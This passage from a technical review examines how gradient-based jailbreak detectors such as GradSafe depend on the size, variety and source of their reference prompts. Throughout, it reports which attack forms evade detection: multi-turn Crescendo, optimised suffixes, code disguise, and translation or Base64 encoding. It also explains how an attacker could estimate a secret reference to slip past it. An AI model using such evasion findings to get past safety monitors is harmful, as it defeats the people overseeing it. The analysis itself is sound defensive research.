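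A pair of reference prompts one standard deviation below the average would score 0.869 on XSTest, less than Llama Guard's 0.889, so GradSafe's lead there depends on which two prompts it uses. Its lead on ToxicChat is larger, but the experiment did not vary the reference prompts on that dataset.

Xie and colleagues report results from a single run, partly because the results are deterministic. Running the same prompts again would give the same score, but it would not show how much the score varies with the choice of prompts. Later comparisons have the same weakness. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* also used a single reference set for its GradSafe baseline, and Sheta and colleagues acknowledge that each of their results reflects a single version of the unsafe reference. If two detectors differ by a few hundredths, a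 different choice of reference prompts might reverse their order.

A larger study of another detector, MTK, gives more reason for caution. MTK compares a prompt's internal activations with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts, drawn from larger datasets using a random seed. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) ran MTK with 50 different seeds on each of four models. The seed in the published configuration ranked second by mean ROC-AUC on Llama-2 and first on the other three models. Seeds picked at random would very rarely rank so high on all four. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen, but a reader who saw only the published configuration would expect MTK to perform better than it does with a typical reference set.

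### What averaging gains

An idealised calculation shows why more harmful prompts should help. Suppose that on some slice all harmful gradients have length 1 and any two of them have cosine similarity $r$. The squared length of the average of $n$ gradients is the mean of all $n^2$ dot products between them. Of these, $n$ are a gradient with itself and equal 1, and the other $n(n-1)$ equal $r$, so

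$$\lVert \bar g \rVert^2 = \frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}.$$

A new harmful prompt has dot product $r$ with each reference gradient and therefore also with their average. Dividing by the length of the average gives its cosine similarity:

$$\cos(g_{\text{new}}, \bar g) = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)r}}.$$

For $r = 0.25$, this is 0.25 with one reference prompt, 0.32 with two, 0.40 with five and 0.44 with ten. It approaches $\sqrt{r}$, or 0.5, as the set grows. Averaging keeps what the harmful gradients share, while the parts specific to each prompt partly cancel.

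A set needs about $4.26(1-r)/r$ prompts to reach 90% of the limit, which is 3 prompts if $r$ is 0.6, 13 if $r$ is 0.25, and 81 if $r$ is 0.05. Xie and colleagues do not report the pairwise similarities of their harmful prompts. An operator could measure them before deciding how many more prompts to write.

A higher cosine similarity does not by itself improve the ranking of prompts. If a safe prompt has cosine similarity $q$ with every harmful reference, its similarity with their average is the same expression with $q$ in place of $r$ in the numerator. Averaging therefore multiplies the harmful and safe scores by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

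The ranking improves because real similarities vary from one reference to another. Suppose a harmful prompt has similarities of 0.05 and 0.45 with references A and B, and a safe prompt has similarities of 0.15 and −0.05. A detector that used only A would rank the safe prompt as more harmful. If the similarity between A and B is 0.25, the harmful prompt scores 0.32 against their average and the safe prompt scores 0.06, so the detector ranks them correctly. As the set grows, one unrepresentative reference has less influence on the ranking.

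The common factor does matter once the detector has a fixed threshold. With $r = 0.25$, a safe prompt whose similarity to every reference is 0.15 scores 0.19 against two references and 0.26 against ten. At GradSafe's threshold of 0.25, only the larger set would produce a false alarm. The pool experiment doesn't show this effect because its only metric, AUPRC, depends on the ranking alone. Anyone who enlarges a reference set should therefore choose the threshold again.

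Averaging gradients over several prompts helps less when the gradients differ in length. For example, if two harmful prompts have gradients at right angles with lengths 3 and 1, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the longer gradient and 0.32 with the shorter, so it mostly represents one prompt. Scaling each gradient to length 1 before averaging would prevent this, but GradSafe does not do so.

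### Comparing a prompt with an average that contains it

GradSafe selects slices by comparing each harmful reference prompt with an average that includes the prompt itself. In the idealised case, the resulting similarity is

$$\cos(g_u, \bar g) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1 + (n-1)r},$$

because the prompt's dot product with the average equals the squared length of the average. For unrelated gradients, $r$ is 0 and this reduces to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

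| Harmful reference prompts | New prompt, $r = 0.25$ | Reference prompt, $r = 0.25$ | Reference prompt, $r = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

With two prompts, the similarities barely differ between a slice on which the harmful gradients agree moderately (0.79) and one on which they do not agree at all (0.71). With ten, the difference is much clearer. A larger set therefore improves the selection of slices as well as the average.

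The formula also shows how much stricter a fixed gap threshold becomes as the set grows. For $r = 0.25$, a gap above 1 requires the safe prompts' average similarity to the reference to be below −0.21 if the reference is built from two harmful prompts, and below −0.43 if it is built from ten. Changing the number of harmful prompts in the pool experiment therefore probably changed how many slices GradSafe kept, as well as the quality of the average. Xie and colleagues do not give the number of slices for the larger sets. Keeping a fixed share of slices, such as the 8% with the largest gaps, would have separated the two effects.

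Leave-one-out comparison removes the bias. It compares each harmful reference prompt with the average of the others:

$$a_i^{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\cos\Big(g_i(u),\; \frac{1}{|U|-1}\sum_{u' \in U,\, u' \neq u} g_i(u')\Big).$$

Unrelated gradients now score 0 whatever the size of the set. Gradients with $r = 0.25$ score 0.25 with two prompts, 0.38 with five and 0.43 with ten. Each value is what a new harmful prompt would score against a set with one prompt fewer, so it slightly underestimates the score against the full set.

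The gap threshold would have to be lowered, because with two prompts a gap above 1 would now require a similarity below −0.75 for the safe ones. Leave-one-out also helps little with only two prompts, because the result then depends entirely on the similarity between them. Leave-one-out needs no extra backward passes if the operator keeps the individual gradients until the selection is finished. Each gradient for Llama-2-7B takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, but the operator can do the calculation one layer at a time.

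The same technique can estimate how new attacks will score, which the operator needs to know to set a threshold. For this estimate, the operator must also repeat the slice selection without the omitted prompt. Otherwise the prompt will have influenced which slices are used to score it, and its score will still be too high.

### GradCoo's steadier results

Yang and colleagues tested how the size of the reference set affects GradCoo, the detector that drops the signs of gradients. Each set contained one to six pairs of a harmful and a safe prompt from GradSafe's pool. They drew five sets of each size and measured performance on XSTest. Performance rose slightly with the number of pairs, and the standard deviation stayed below 1%. They conclude that two pairs are enough and that the method is robust to the choice of prompts.

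GradSafe's standard deviation with two harmful prompts was over four times GradCoo's, on the same benchmark and with prompts from the same pool. An easy benchmark cannot explain that difference, so GradCoo's design is probably part of the reason. GradCoo does not select slices, a step that depends on very few prompts. Dropping the signs may also help, because replacing a reference prompt can then no longer turn agreement into disagreement on a whole row of weights. Yang and colleagues did not test either explanation, for example by repeating the draws with GradSafe's scoring.

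The small number of draws leaves some doubt. If a tenth of all possible sets were bad, five draws would miss all of them 59% of the time, and ten draws would miss them 35% of the time. GradSafe's large spread could come from a single bad pair that GradCoo's draws happened not to include. But GradCoo stayed below 1% at all six sizes, so luck is less likely to explain the whole result.

XSTest is easy, which limits what the experiment shows about real use. GradCoo's AUPRC there is already so high that a perfect reference set could add only 0.045. GradCoo scores lower on ToxicChat, so results could differ far more between reference sets there, but neither GradCoo's experiment nor GradSafe's included that benchmark. Chiniya and colleagues also found ToxicChat the hardest of their three benchmarks, and they attribute the better results on XSTest to a clearer boundary between safe and harmful prompts.

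Results can change a great deal when the test becomes harder. Sheta and colleagues tested how well GradSafe separated multi-turn jailbreaks from harmless conversations, using the same attacks and unsafe reference each time. They measured a ROC-AUC of 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic and 0.76 when they came from real users. Sets of reference prompts that perform equally well on clean data may therefore perform differently on real traffic.

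### Stable averages and unstable detection

How well GradSafe works also depends on the form of the attack. *JBShield* (2025), which introduces a detector based on internal activations, includes GradSafe as a baseline. On Llama-2-7B, GradSafe had an F1 of 0.98 against GCG, an attack that appends an automatically optimised string to the request, and 0.56 against jailbreaks written by ordinary users. It had an F1 of 0 against requests translated into Zulu or encoded in Base64. XSTest contains none of these attacks, so the two experiments on set size cannot show whether more reference prompts would help detect them.

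The *JBShield* detector needed different numbers of prompts for different attacks. Its developers built it on Mistral-7B using between 10 and 50 prompts of each kind (benign, harmful and jailbreak), with the jailbreak prompts taken from the attack being detected. Thirty worked best for three attacks, including GCG, while ten were enough for the other six. For two of those six, adding more prompts made detection worse, which the developers attribute to overfitting. GradSafe's reference prompts are not examples of the attack under test, so these numbers do not carry over to it, but they are a reason to measure the effect of set size separately for each attack.

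Even hundreds of reference prompts do not guarantee stable detection. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's 1,600 reference prompts while keeping the test prompts fixed, and reset the threshold after every draw to flag about 5% of benign prompts. On Mistral, the share of SAA attacks (which combine a fixed template with an optimised suffix) that MTK caught ranged from 0 to 100%, although the overall ROC-AUC changed little across the released seeds. The researchers caution that the variation between reference sets did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from sampling test prompts, so the choice of references may not be the main source of variation in general.

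Such a large swing is possible because the SAA prompts in their data all contain the same underlying request and get similar scores. A small shift in the scores or the threshold can change the classification of nearly all of them at once. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

MTK ranks a prompt's nearest neighbours among the references, so individual references may affect its results more than they affect those of a detector that averages. GradSafe's scores are similarly concentrated, though. On Llama-2 it caught 81% of the SAA prompts when the threshold allowed 5% false positives, and none when it allowed 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues describe varying GradSafe's reference sets too, but give no figures. Detection of a single attack could change a lot even if the standard deviation in overall performance were below 1%, as it was for GradCoo.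 To detect such changes, an experiment on set size would have to report the share of each attack caught at a fixed false positive rate, for every draw.

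## Which kinds of harmful prompt the set should contain

Adding prompts to a reference set helps less if they all ask for similar things in similar ways. Harmful prompts can differ in subject, such as weapons, drugs or false news, and in form. A plain prompt asks directly, a role-play prompt gives the model a character or a story, an obfuscated prompt encodes or translates the request, and a persuasive prompt gives the model a reason to comply, such as a professional need. A user can also put the whole request in one message or spread it over a conversation. A reference set needs variety only where these differences change the gradient.

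### What GradSafe's pool contains

Xie and colleagues wrote ten harmful prompts for their experiment on set size. Chiniya and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both took their larger reference sets from the same pool. Seven of the ten prompts concern false information, and only two are framed like jailbreaks.

| Subject | Plain | Jailbreak-style frame |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 6 | 1 |
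| Illegal drugs | 1 | 0 |
| Explosives | 1 | 0 |
| Sexual content | 0 | 1 |

All ten harmful prompts are single messages. The pool has no obfuscated or persuasive prompts, and none about hacking, self-harm or harassment. Nine of the ten harmful prompts ask the model to write a text, such as a news story or an advertisement, while seven of the ten safe prompts ask for instructions or explanations. A detector built from the whole pool might therefore respond partly to the difference between writing tasks and how-to questions.

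The pool contains one useful control. A harmful prompt and a safe prompt about a vacation are introduced by the same storyteller role, word for word. With both in the reference set, the role alone would not distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones. Xie and colleagues never used the two together, because they varied only one half of the pool at a time, but the set Chiniya and colleagues used includes both.

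Random draws from this pool change the size of the reference set much more than its composition. Of the 252 possible sets of five harmful prompts, 231 (92%) contain at least three prompts about false information. Of the 45 possible pairs, 28 contain no framed prompt. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how GradSafe would perform with reference prompts on other subjects or in other forms.

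Random draws from a single dataset can be misleading, as a measurement on internal activations shows. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated a refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts that the model answered from the average on harmful prompts that it refused. Directions from random samples of 32 prompts of each type had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 with the direction from the full training data, but the similarity between directions from the training data and one from XSTest was only 0.70.

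GradSafe's default pair is more varied than most pairs from the pool, since its two prompts differ in both subject and form. Its above-average result is consistent with variety helping, but one pair is very weak evidence. Grouping the results of all 45 pairs by subject and form would be a better test.

### Which differences should change the gradient

Llama-2 opens nearly all its refusals the same way, so a harmful prompt's subject should make little difference to the part of the gradient that depends on the model's likely reply. The subject still affects the gradient through the activations that enter each weight matrix.

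Research on activations suggests that refusals on different subjects have much in common. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 categories of request, including hate speech, help with crime, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between any two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for safety and content policy categories were more similar to one another than to the rest. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) concludes that a single direction is enough for refusals of harmful requests across tasks, but that the directions for harmless requests that models wrongly refuse vary with the task. If gradients behave the same way, varying the subject may matter more for the safe reference prompts than for the harmful ones.

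The form of a prompt should matter more, because a jailbreak is meant to change what the model writes. If the jailbreak fails and the model is about to refuse, the gradient should resemble that of the plain request. If it succeeds and the model is about to write "Sure", the loss is close to zero and the direction of the small remaining gradient means little. If the model is about to write something else, such as the first line of a program, the gradient moves probability from that opening to "Sure", as it would for a harmless programming request. The attacks an operator most needs to catch may therefore be the least similar to the reference.

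Xie and colleagues treat "unsafe" and "jailbreak" as the same thing, but most of the prompts in their harmful pool are unsafe but aren't jailbreaks. The safe storyteller prompt uses a jailbreak's framing to ask for something harmless. A high score on plain requests, such as those in XSTest, doesn't show that the detector still works once a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing.

Models may also represent the harm in a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2. If a jailbreak suppresses the refusal but leaves the representation of harm intact, a detector based on harmfulness could still detect it, while one that depends on the upcoming refusal would fail.

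A detector that scores each message separately should be much worse at catching a harmful request spread over several messages. If a message is harmless on its own, the model would answer it, and its gradient should look like that of any other harmless prompt. Adding such messages to the harmful references would be counterproductive, because it would move their average gradient towards that of ordinary questions.

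### How an average hides a minority

Suppose that a reference set contains two kinds of harmful prompt. On some slice, all gradients have length 1, gradients of the same kind are identical, and gradients of different kinds are at right angles. If the minority kind makes up a share $m$ of the set, its cosine similarity with the average is

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + (1-m)^2}}.$$

If the reference set has nine prompts of one kind and one of the other, new prompts of the majority kind score 0.99 and those of the minority kind score 0.11. At GradSafe's cut-off of 0.25, the detector would miss all new prompts of the minority kind, despite the example in the set. With an even mix, both kinds score 0.71. The last column below shows the minority's score if the two kinds instead have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is in the range that Joad and colleagues found for activations.

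| Minority prompts in ten | Majority score, unrelated kinds | Minority score, unrelated kinds | Minority score, similarity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

If subjects overlap as much in gradients as they do in activations, a rare subject would therefore remain detectable, but a rare form might not. GradSafe's pool has two framed prompts in ten. In the worst case, where framed and plain prompts have nothing in common, a framed prompt would score just below the cut-off, but they probably do share something.

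*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives an example of the same effect in Gemma-2-9B. A refusal direction computed from harmful and normal prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the paper's component for harmful requests, but only 0.24 with its component for a second category of refusals, labelled self-reference.

Counting prompts can understate the imbalance, because larger gradients dominate GradSafe's average. A jailbreak that brings the model close to writing "Sure" has a low loss and usually a small gradient, so jailbreaks may have little influence on the average even when they make up half the set.

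The mix also affects which slices GradSafe keeps. On a slice where the two kinds have unrelated gradients, the harmful references' average similarity to their own mean is 0.91 with a nine-to-one mix and 0.71 with an even one. For the gap to exceed 1, the safe prompts' average similarity must be below −0.09 with the nine-to-one mix and below −0.29 with the even one. An even mix is therefore more likely to drop slices that work for only one kind and keep those where both kinds have similar gradients.

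### Balancing, several references and the highest match

The simplest remedy is to include equal numbers of each kind and scale every gradient to length 1. This raises the scores of kinds that would otherwise be in the minority but lowers the scores of the others. With $k$ unrelated, equally represented kinds, a prompt of any one kind scores $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.5 for four kinds and 0.32 for ten. The operator may have to lower the threshold to keep catching harmful prompts, and more benign prompts will then exceed it.

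Alternatively, the detector can store a separate reference for each kind and use the highest similarity as the score. In the example with two unrelated kinds, both would then score 1. Storing more references requires more memory but no more backward passes, since the detector compares the same gradient with each reference.

Neither the balanced average nor the highest match always produces fewer false alarms. A benign prompt with a similarity of 0.4 to both kinds of harmful prompt scores 0.57 against the balanced average, close to the 0.71 of a real attack, but only 0.4 under the highest match. A benign prompt with similarities of 0.6 and −0.4 scores only 0.14 against the average, because the negative similarity offsets much of the positive one, but 0.6 under the highest match, which ignores the negative similarity.

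Taking the highest match also gives each benign prompt several chances to trigger an alarm. If five references each flag 1% of benign prompts independently, together they flag 4.9%. The total is lower when related references flag the same prompts, but it can reach 5% if no two references flag the same prompt. To guarantee a total of at most 1%, the operator would have to set each reference's threshold to flag only 0.2% of benign prompts, and estimating such a low rate takes thousands of them. Splitting a small set also makes each reference less stable. Ten prompts divided among five kinds leave two per reference, the number at which GradSafe's results varied most.

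*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) tested several stored references, but with text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) instead of gradients. Qiu and Li fine-tuned an embedding model on labelled examples, grouped the harmful and benign examples into clusters, and stored the centre of each cluster. Their detector compares a prompt's distance to the nearest harmful centre with its distance to the nearest benign one. The benign centres should limit the false alarms caused by taking the highest match, because a benign prompt near a harmful centre may be even nearer to a benign one.

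The detector's accuracy was 94.1% on WildGuardMix and 95.2% on WildJailbreak, two datasets that include adversarial prompts. A classifier trained on the same embeddings was 0.3 percentage points more accurate on each. However, Qiu and Li always used between 4 and 12 clusters, so the results do not show how much several centres improve on one. They also built the centres from thousands of examples, far more than a gradient reference set contains.

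Their test on conversations shows more clearly how much taking a maximum can raise the false positive rate, although the maximum there was over messages instead of references. When the detector scored each benign example as one complete prompt, it wrongly flagged 11%. When it scored every user message separately and flagged the conversation if any message exceeded the threshold, it wrongly flagged 51%. Adding the earlier messages to each input reduced this to 22%. About half of the benign examples deliberately contain harmful vocabulary, so rates on ordinary traffic may be lower. The threshold also came from complete prompts and may not have suited fragments.

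### Detecting jailbreaks without examples of them

New forms of jailbreak keep appearing, so even a varied reference set will lack some of them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this situation in *Alert*. The detector's developer may use benign prompts and plain harmful requests, but no jailbreaks. The test set contains harmful requests that an attack has rewritten, along with benign prompts.

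They applied three attacks to the same collections of harmful requests. AutoDAN and Adaptive Attack automatically optimise the text of a prompt, and CodeChameleon disguises the request as a programming task. The results below are for Llama 3 8B on requests from AdvBench. The accuracy and F1 scores imply a test set of 104 attacks and 104 benign prompts, which lets us calculate how many attacks GradSafe caught.

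| Attack | Attack success rate | Caught by GradSafe | GradSafe F1 | Alert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 92% | 94 of 104 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Adaptive Attack | 95% | 0 of 104 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| CodeChameleon | 99% | 1 of 104 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The underlying requests come from the same collection, so differences in how well GradSafe detects the attacks are useful evidence about the effect of form. GradSafe's F1 on Adaptive Attack and CodeChameleon never exceeded 0.02 on any of the three models and three datasets. The attacks' success alone does not explain the misses, since AutoDAN also succeeded on most requests and GradSafe caught most of its prompts, possibly because AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreak templates, which may resemble the template in GradSafe's default pair. Even for AutoDAN, GradSafe's F1 on Llama 3 fell to 0.64 on XSTest and 0.57 on StrongREJECT, another collection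 of harmful requests, so something besides the type of attack must affect the gradient.

A cut-off set too high could also explain the misses. GradSafe wrongly flagged only one of the 104 benign prompts in each of these tests, so there was room to lower the cut-off. Lin and colleagues ran the baselines with their default settings. They describe re-tuning the thresholds of three other detectors on plain prompts but list no such adjustment for GradSafe. They report accuracy and F1, which depend on the cut-off, but not ROC-AUC, so we can't tell whether the attacks scored somewhat higher than the benign prompts but still below the cut-off, or were indistinguishable from them.

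GradSafe's default pair does not strictly fit the test's rules either, because one of the two prompts is a jailbreak. Lin and colleagues did not test the effect of variety directly, which would mean building one GradSafe reference from plain requests alone and another from plain requests and one type of jailbreak, then comparing their ROC-AUC on a different type. The developers of another detector, *JBShield*, built it with examples of the attack under test. When it had only plain requests to learn from, it scored an F1 of 0 on all three attacks in the table. This suggests that some detectors may need examples of jailbreaks, though Lin and colleagues did not run JBShield with such examples for comparison.

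Alert shows that other detectors may not need them. It trains two small classifiers on activations from the model's fourth layer, using only benign and plain harmful prompts, and gives less weight to tokens whose activations are unusual. Its success suggests that choosing a signal that persists when a prompt's form changes can matter more than collecting prompts in many forms. But the test may overstate how well it works. Lin and colleagues made benign prompts that closely matched the wording of the plain harmful requests, but did not apply the attacks to any of them, so a detector that tended to classify strange-looking text as harmful would also have done well. Testing on harmless requests in jailbreak templates would have ruled this out.

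### Requests spread over a conversation

Sheta and colleagues tested GradSafe on two families of multi-turn attack, using Llama 3.1 8B and 2,000 real conversations as the benign examples. Their best version scored each user message separately and gave the conversation the highest of those scores. On 537 attacks written by people, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.81. The results varied with the tactic that the attacker used:

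| Tactic | Attacks | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 146 | 0.76 |
| Obfuscation | 156 | 0.79 |
| Hidden intention | 109 | 0.80 |
| Output format | 23 | 0.89 |
| Request framing | 68 | 0.90 |
| Injection | 32 | 0.90 |

Direct requests scored lowest, which is surprising because they should be the most like plain harmful prompts. By a standard approximation, the standard error is about 0.02 for direct requests and 0.04 for injection, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Attackers who frame a request or inject instructions may use more commanding language, which is rare in real users' harmless messages. The subjects of the attacks may also differ between tactics. Sheta and colleagues did not separate subject from tactic, and they describe the reference only as an average over a set of unsafe seed prompts. Readers therefore can't tell from the results whether the tactics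 that scored well were better represented in the reference.

The second family, Crescendo, consists of automated conversations that begin with harmless-looking questions and gradually move towards the harmful subject. Sheta and colleagues ran it on 200 harmful objectives and confirmed that 149 succeeded. The ROC-AUC on these was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.55). It fell to 0.31 when up to three consecutive messages were joined before scoring, which means that successful attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations.

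The other 51 runs failed for technical reasons, and the dataset stores each of them as a single plain request. Including them raised the single-message ROC-AUC to 0.586. ROC-AUC is an average over attacks when the benign set stays the same, so the value for the 51 plain requests alone must be

$$\frac{200 \times 0.5856 - 149 \times 0.5018}{51} \approx 0.83.$$

GradSafe thus ranked plain requests from this collection fairly well but failed when the attacker spread similar requests over a conversation. The 51 runs are not a random sample, because they are the ones in which the attacking model's prompt grew too long, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

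Conversation length may account for part of the low score. Sheta and colleagues matched the benign conversations in length to the human-written attacks, so 580 of the 2,000 are long. Successful Crescendo attacks averaged 3.1 user messages. A longer conversation has more chances to produce one high score. Length cannot be the main reason, however, because the 51 plain requests had one message each and still reached 0.83.

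Sheta and colleagues suggest several other reasons. Crescendo messages are neutral and formal, the early ones are harmless, and the harmful content usually appears in the model's replies, which their detector does not read. More varied harmful references would not make up for the missing replies. A detector might need to compute the gradient after the whole conversation, including the replies, and compare it with references from similar conversations.

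However, including more of the conversation does not always help. On the human-written attacks, joining all the user messages reduced GradSafe's ROC-AUC from 0.81 to 0.74, which Sheta and colleagues attribute to harmless messages diluting the signal. In Qiu and Li's test, adding earlier messages raised accuracy from 77% to 89%. Those attacks spread ciphered instructions over several messages, so each message alone may contain too little to recognise. The two tests also used different detectors, so it is unclear how much of the contrast is due to the attacks.

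Sheta and colleagues also tried a reference built from multi-turn attacks. In a pilot with 20 attacks and 20 benign conversations, with conversations split into windows of three messages, this reference scored a ROC-AUC of 0.751, compared with 0.781 for the original. They conclude that changing the reference alone does not solve the problem.

The pilot is too small to settle this. It has only 400 pairs, each made up of an attack and a benign conversation, and the two results differ by 12 pairs. One attack scoring below 12 more benign conversations would account for the whole difference. In the full experiment, with 537 attacks and 2,000 benign conversations, the 95% interval for the difference between one-message and three-message scoring was about ±0.016. With only 20 attacks, the interval would be about five times as wide, roughly ±0.08, even with all 2,000 benign conversations. The multi-turn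 reference could therefore be clearly better or clearly worse than the original. The pilot also replaced one kind of reference with another instead of combining them, so even a much larger version would not show whether a mixed set helps.

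## Where reference prompts come from, including prompts the model writes itself

GradSafe's two default harmful prompts come from an earlier paper and, with changes, from a public website for sharing jailbreaks. Xie and colleagues say that they wrote each prompt in their larger pool with ChatGPT's help. But the pool's ten harmful requests include both borrowed prompts and a variant of the fake-news request, so ChatGPT could have helped with at most seven of them. Yang and colleagues reused prompts from the pool, as did Chiniya and colleagues, so three detectors depend on one small collection. None of the three papers compares it with prompts from elsewhere.

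### Four sources

An operator can write reference prompts by hand, take them from public collections or logs, have another model write them, or have the protected model write them. No published study seems to have compared the four, so the ratings below are inferred from how each source works rather than measured.

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Label quality | Overlap with test data | Ease of guessing |
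|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Hours for ten prompts | What the writers think of | High with a second reader | Low, unless they copy known examples | Low if private |
| Public collections | Very low | Broad but uneven | Mixed | High | High |
| The operator's logs | Mostly labelling | Attacks that staff noticed | Depends on review | High if the test uses the same logs | Low |
| Another model | Low | Broad if given a list of harms | Needs checking | Hard to rule out | Medium |
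| The protected model | Low | Harms it recognises and will write about | Shares the model's errors | Hard to rule out | High if the weights are public |

GradSafe needs two harmful prompts and Gradient-Controlled Decoding needs ten, and a person could write either set in an afternoon. Generating the prompts with a model saves much effort only if the operator wants dozens of prompts in many categories or wants to replace them often.

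Overlap with the test data is the main problem with public collections, because researchers build many tests from the same requests. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, used the same 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark for at least six different attacks. A reference set drawn from JailbreakBench would share its requests with all of these tests, even if no test prompt matched a reference word for word. Jailbreak websites carry a similar risk, since people post templates there for others to copy. The jailbreaks in ToxicChat may therefore include prompts related to GradSafe's template. Xie and colleagues call their reference prompts independent of the test data but do not describe a search for near copies.

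A detector with one public jailbreak template among its reference prompts can still miss many other public jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues tested GradSafe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had written and shared, and 61% got through, compared with 5% of AutoDAN's automatically optimised prompts. They probably used GradSafe's published prompts and cut-off. If so, the template helped little against most other handwritten jailbreaks, although a cut-off chosen for Llama 2 may also have been too high for Llama 3.

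Operators need to check the labels in public collections against their own policy. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) started with RedTeam-2K, a collection of about 2,000 harmful requests, and used the model GPT-OSS-120B to keep only the explicitly harmful ones. After this filter and a further step that generated a response to each request, 1,492 remained. Of the roughly one quarter lost, some requests may have dropped out in the second step and others may be harmful without being explicit, so the loss is not an error rate. It does suggest that an operator who copied prompts from the collection at random could end up with some unclear ones.

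An operator's own logs are closer to real attacks and harder for outsiders to see. But they contain only the attacks that someone noticed, and an attacker who expects the operator to build references from flagged prompts could send misleading ones.

### Why a secret set is easier to guess than it looks

If a reference set is published, an attacker who has the model's weights can compute the unsafe gradient reference. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced the MTK detector, tests GradSafe against an attacker who knows the reference and tries to lower a prompt's similarity to it. Keeping the prompts private stops the attacker from computing the reference directly, but they can still estimate it by writing other harmful prompts and averaging their gradients.

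Suppose again that all harmful gradients have length 1 and any two have cosine similarity $r$. If the operator and the attacker each average $n$ different prompts, the cosine similarity between their two averages is

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For $r = 0.25$, this is 0.40 with two prompts in each set, 0.77 with ten and 0.94 with fifty. A larger set gives a better reference because it captures what harmful gradients have in common, but an attacker can estimate those common features from other prompts. Keeping the prompts secret therefore protects small, idiosyncratic sets best, although these are also the least reliable.

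Publishing a set also lets readers check claims about it. Chiniya and colleagues attribute one false alarm, on a question about how the tax authorities handle fraud, to the word "fraud", which they say overlaps with the vocabulary of their harmful prompts. The word does not appear in the ten harmful prompts they print, so the explanation must be wrong or at least incomplete.

### What counts as self-generated

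A reference set is self-generated if the model whose gradients the detector uses also wrote the prompts, even if people supplied the list of harms and the instructions and rejected some drafts. If an operator protects a closed model by computing gradients on an open one, the set is self-generated only if the open model wrote it, because any benefit from matching prompts to gradients depends on that model.

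This definition excludes several related uses of models. GPT-OSS-120B selected requests from RedTeam-2K but did not write them. ChatGPT helped write GradSafe's pool, but the gradients came from Llama-2. The definition also excludes using a model to label or rewrite prompts that people wrote. Wrongly omitted requests are easier to find when a model selects prompts than when it writes them, because a person can read the rejected prompts but has no list of the requests the model never produced.

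No known published gradient-based detector uses self-generated references by this definition. SelfGrader provides the closest evidence, but it does not use gradients and, despite its name, another model writes its examples.

### SelfGrader's anchor examples

SelfGrader uses a model, by default the protected model itself, to grade a user's prompt on a numerical scale. It calculates the grade by averaging the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, rather than waiting for a written grade. It does this once for how malicious the prompt is and once for how benign, then averages the maliciousness score with the reverse of the benignness score. On a scale from 0 to 100, a prompt with a maliciousness score of 80 and a benignness score of 30 gets a final score of (80 + 70)/2, or 75. The detector blocks prompts that score above the midpoint.

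The instructions include graded sample questions, called anchor examples, which show the model what the scores mean. GPT-5 writes them from a list of ten kinds of harm, such as deception, privacy violations and self-harm, with a range of permitted scores for each, and must include harmless, borderline and clearly harmful questions. GPT-5 then checks whether each draft has the right format, belongs to its category and has a suitable score, and Zhang and colleagues discard or regenerate those that fail. They also remove near-duplicates and read the rest. One or two rounds of automatic checking are usually enough.

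Adding the examples cut the share of attack prompts that passed the detector from 70.3% to 2.5%, averaged over six kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The false positive rate rose from 0.7% to 1.9%, which is still low. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the generation five times, the share of attacks that passed varied by no more than 0.5%.

This is good evidence that a model can write usable examples for a detector, and that good results don't depend on one particular set of examples. It is weaker evidence that the same is true of reference prompts for gradient detectors. SelfGrader's instructions name the harmful categories and stay the same when the examples change, which probably makes its results steadier. A gradient detector has no such instructions, so it relies entirely on the model's training and the reference prompts to identify harm.

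In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues imagined an operator who wants to block all medical questions, and added a medical category and matching examples to SelfGrader. The share of questions blocked rose from 0.4% to 94.3% on one medical benchmark and from 0.7% to 92.7% on another, while false positives on ordinary instructions rose only from 1.36% to 1.40%. SelfGrader can adopt a new policy because the model receives the policy as input. Llama 3 normally answers medical questions, so GradSafe would have no refusal to detect if it used them as reference prompts. It might still detect the subject from the activations, but nobody has shown that this works.

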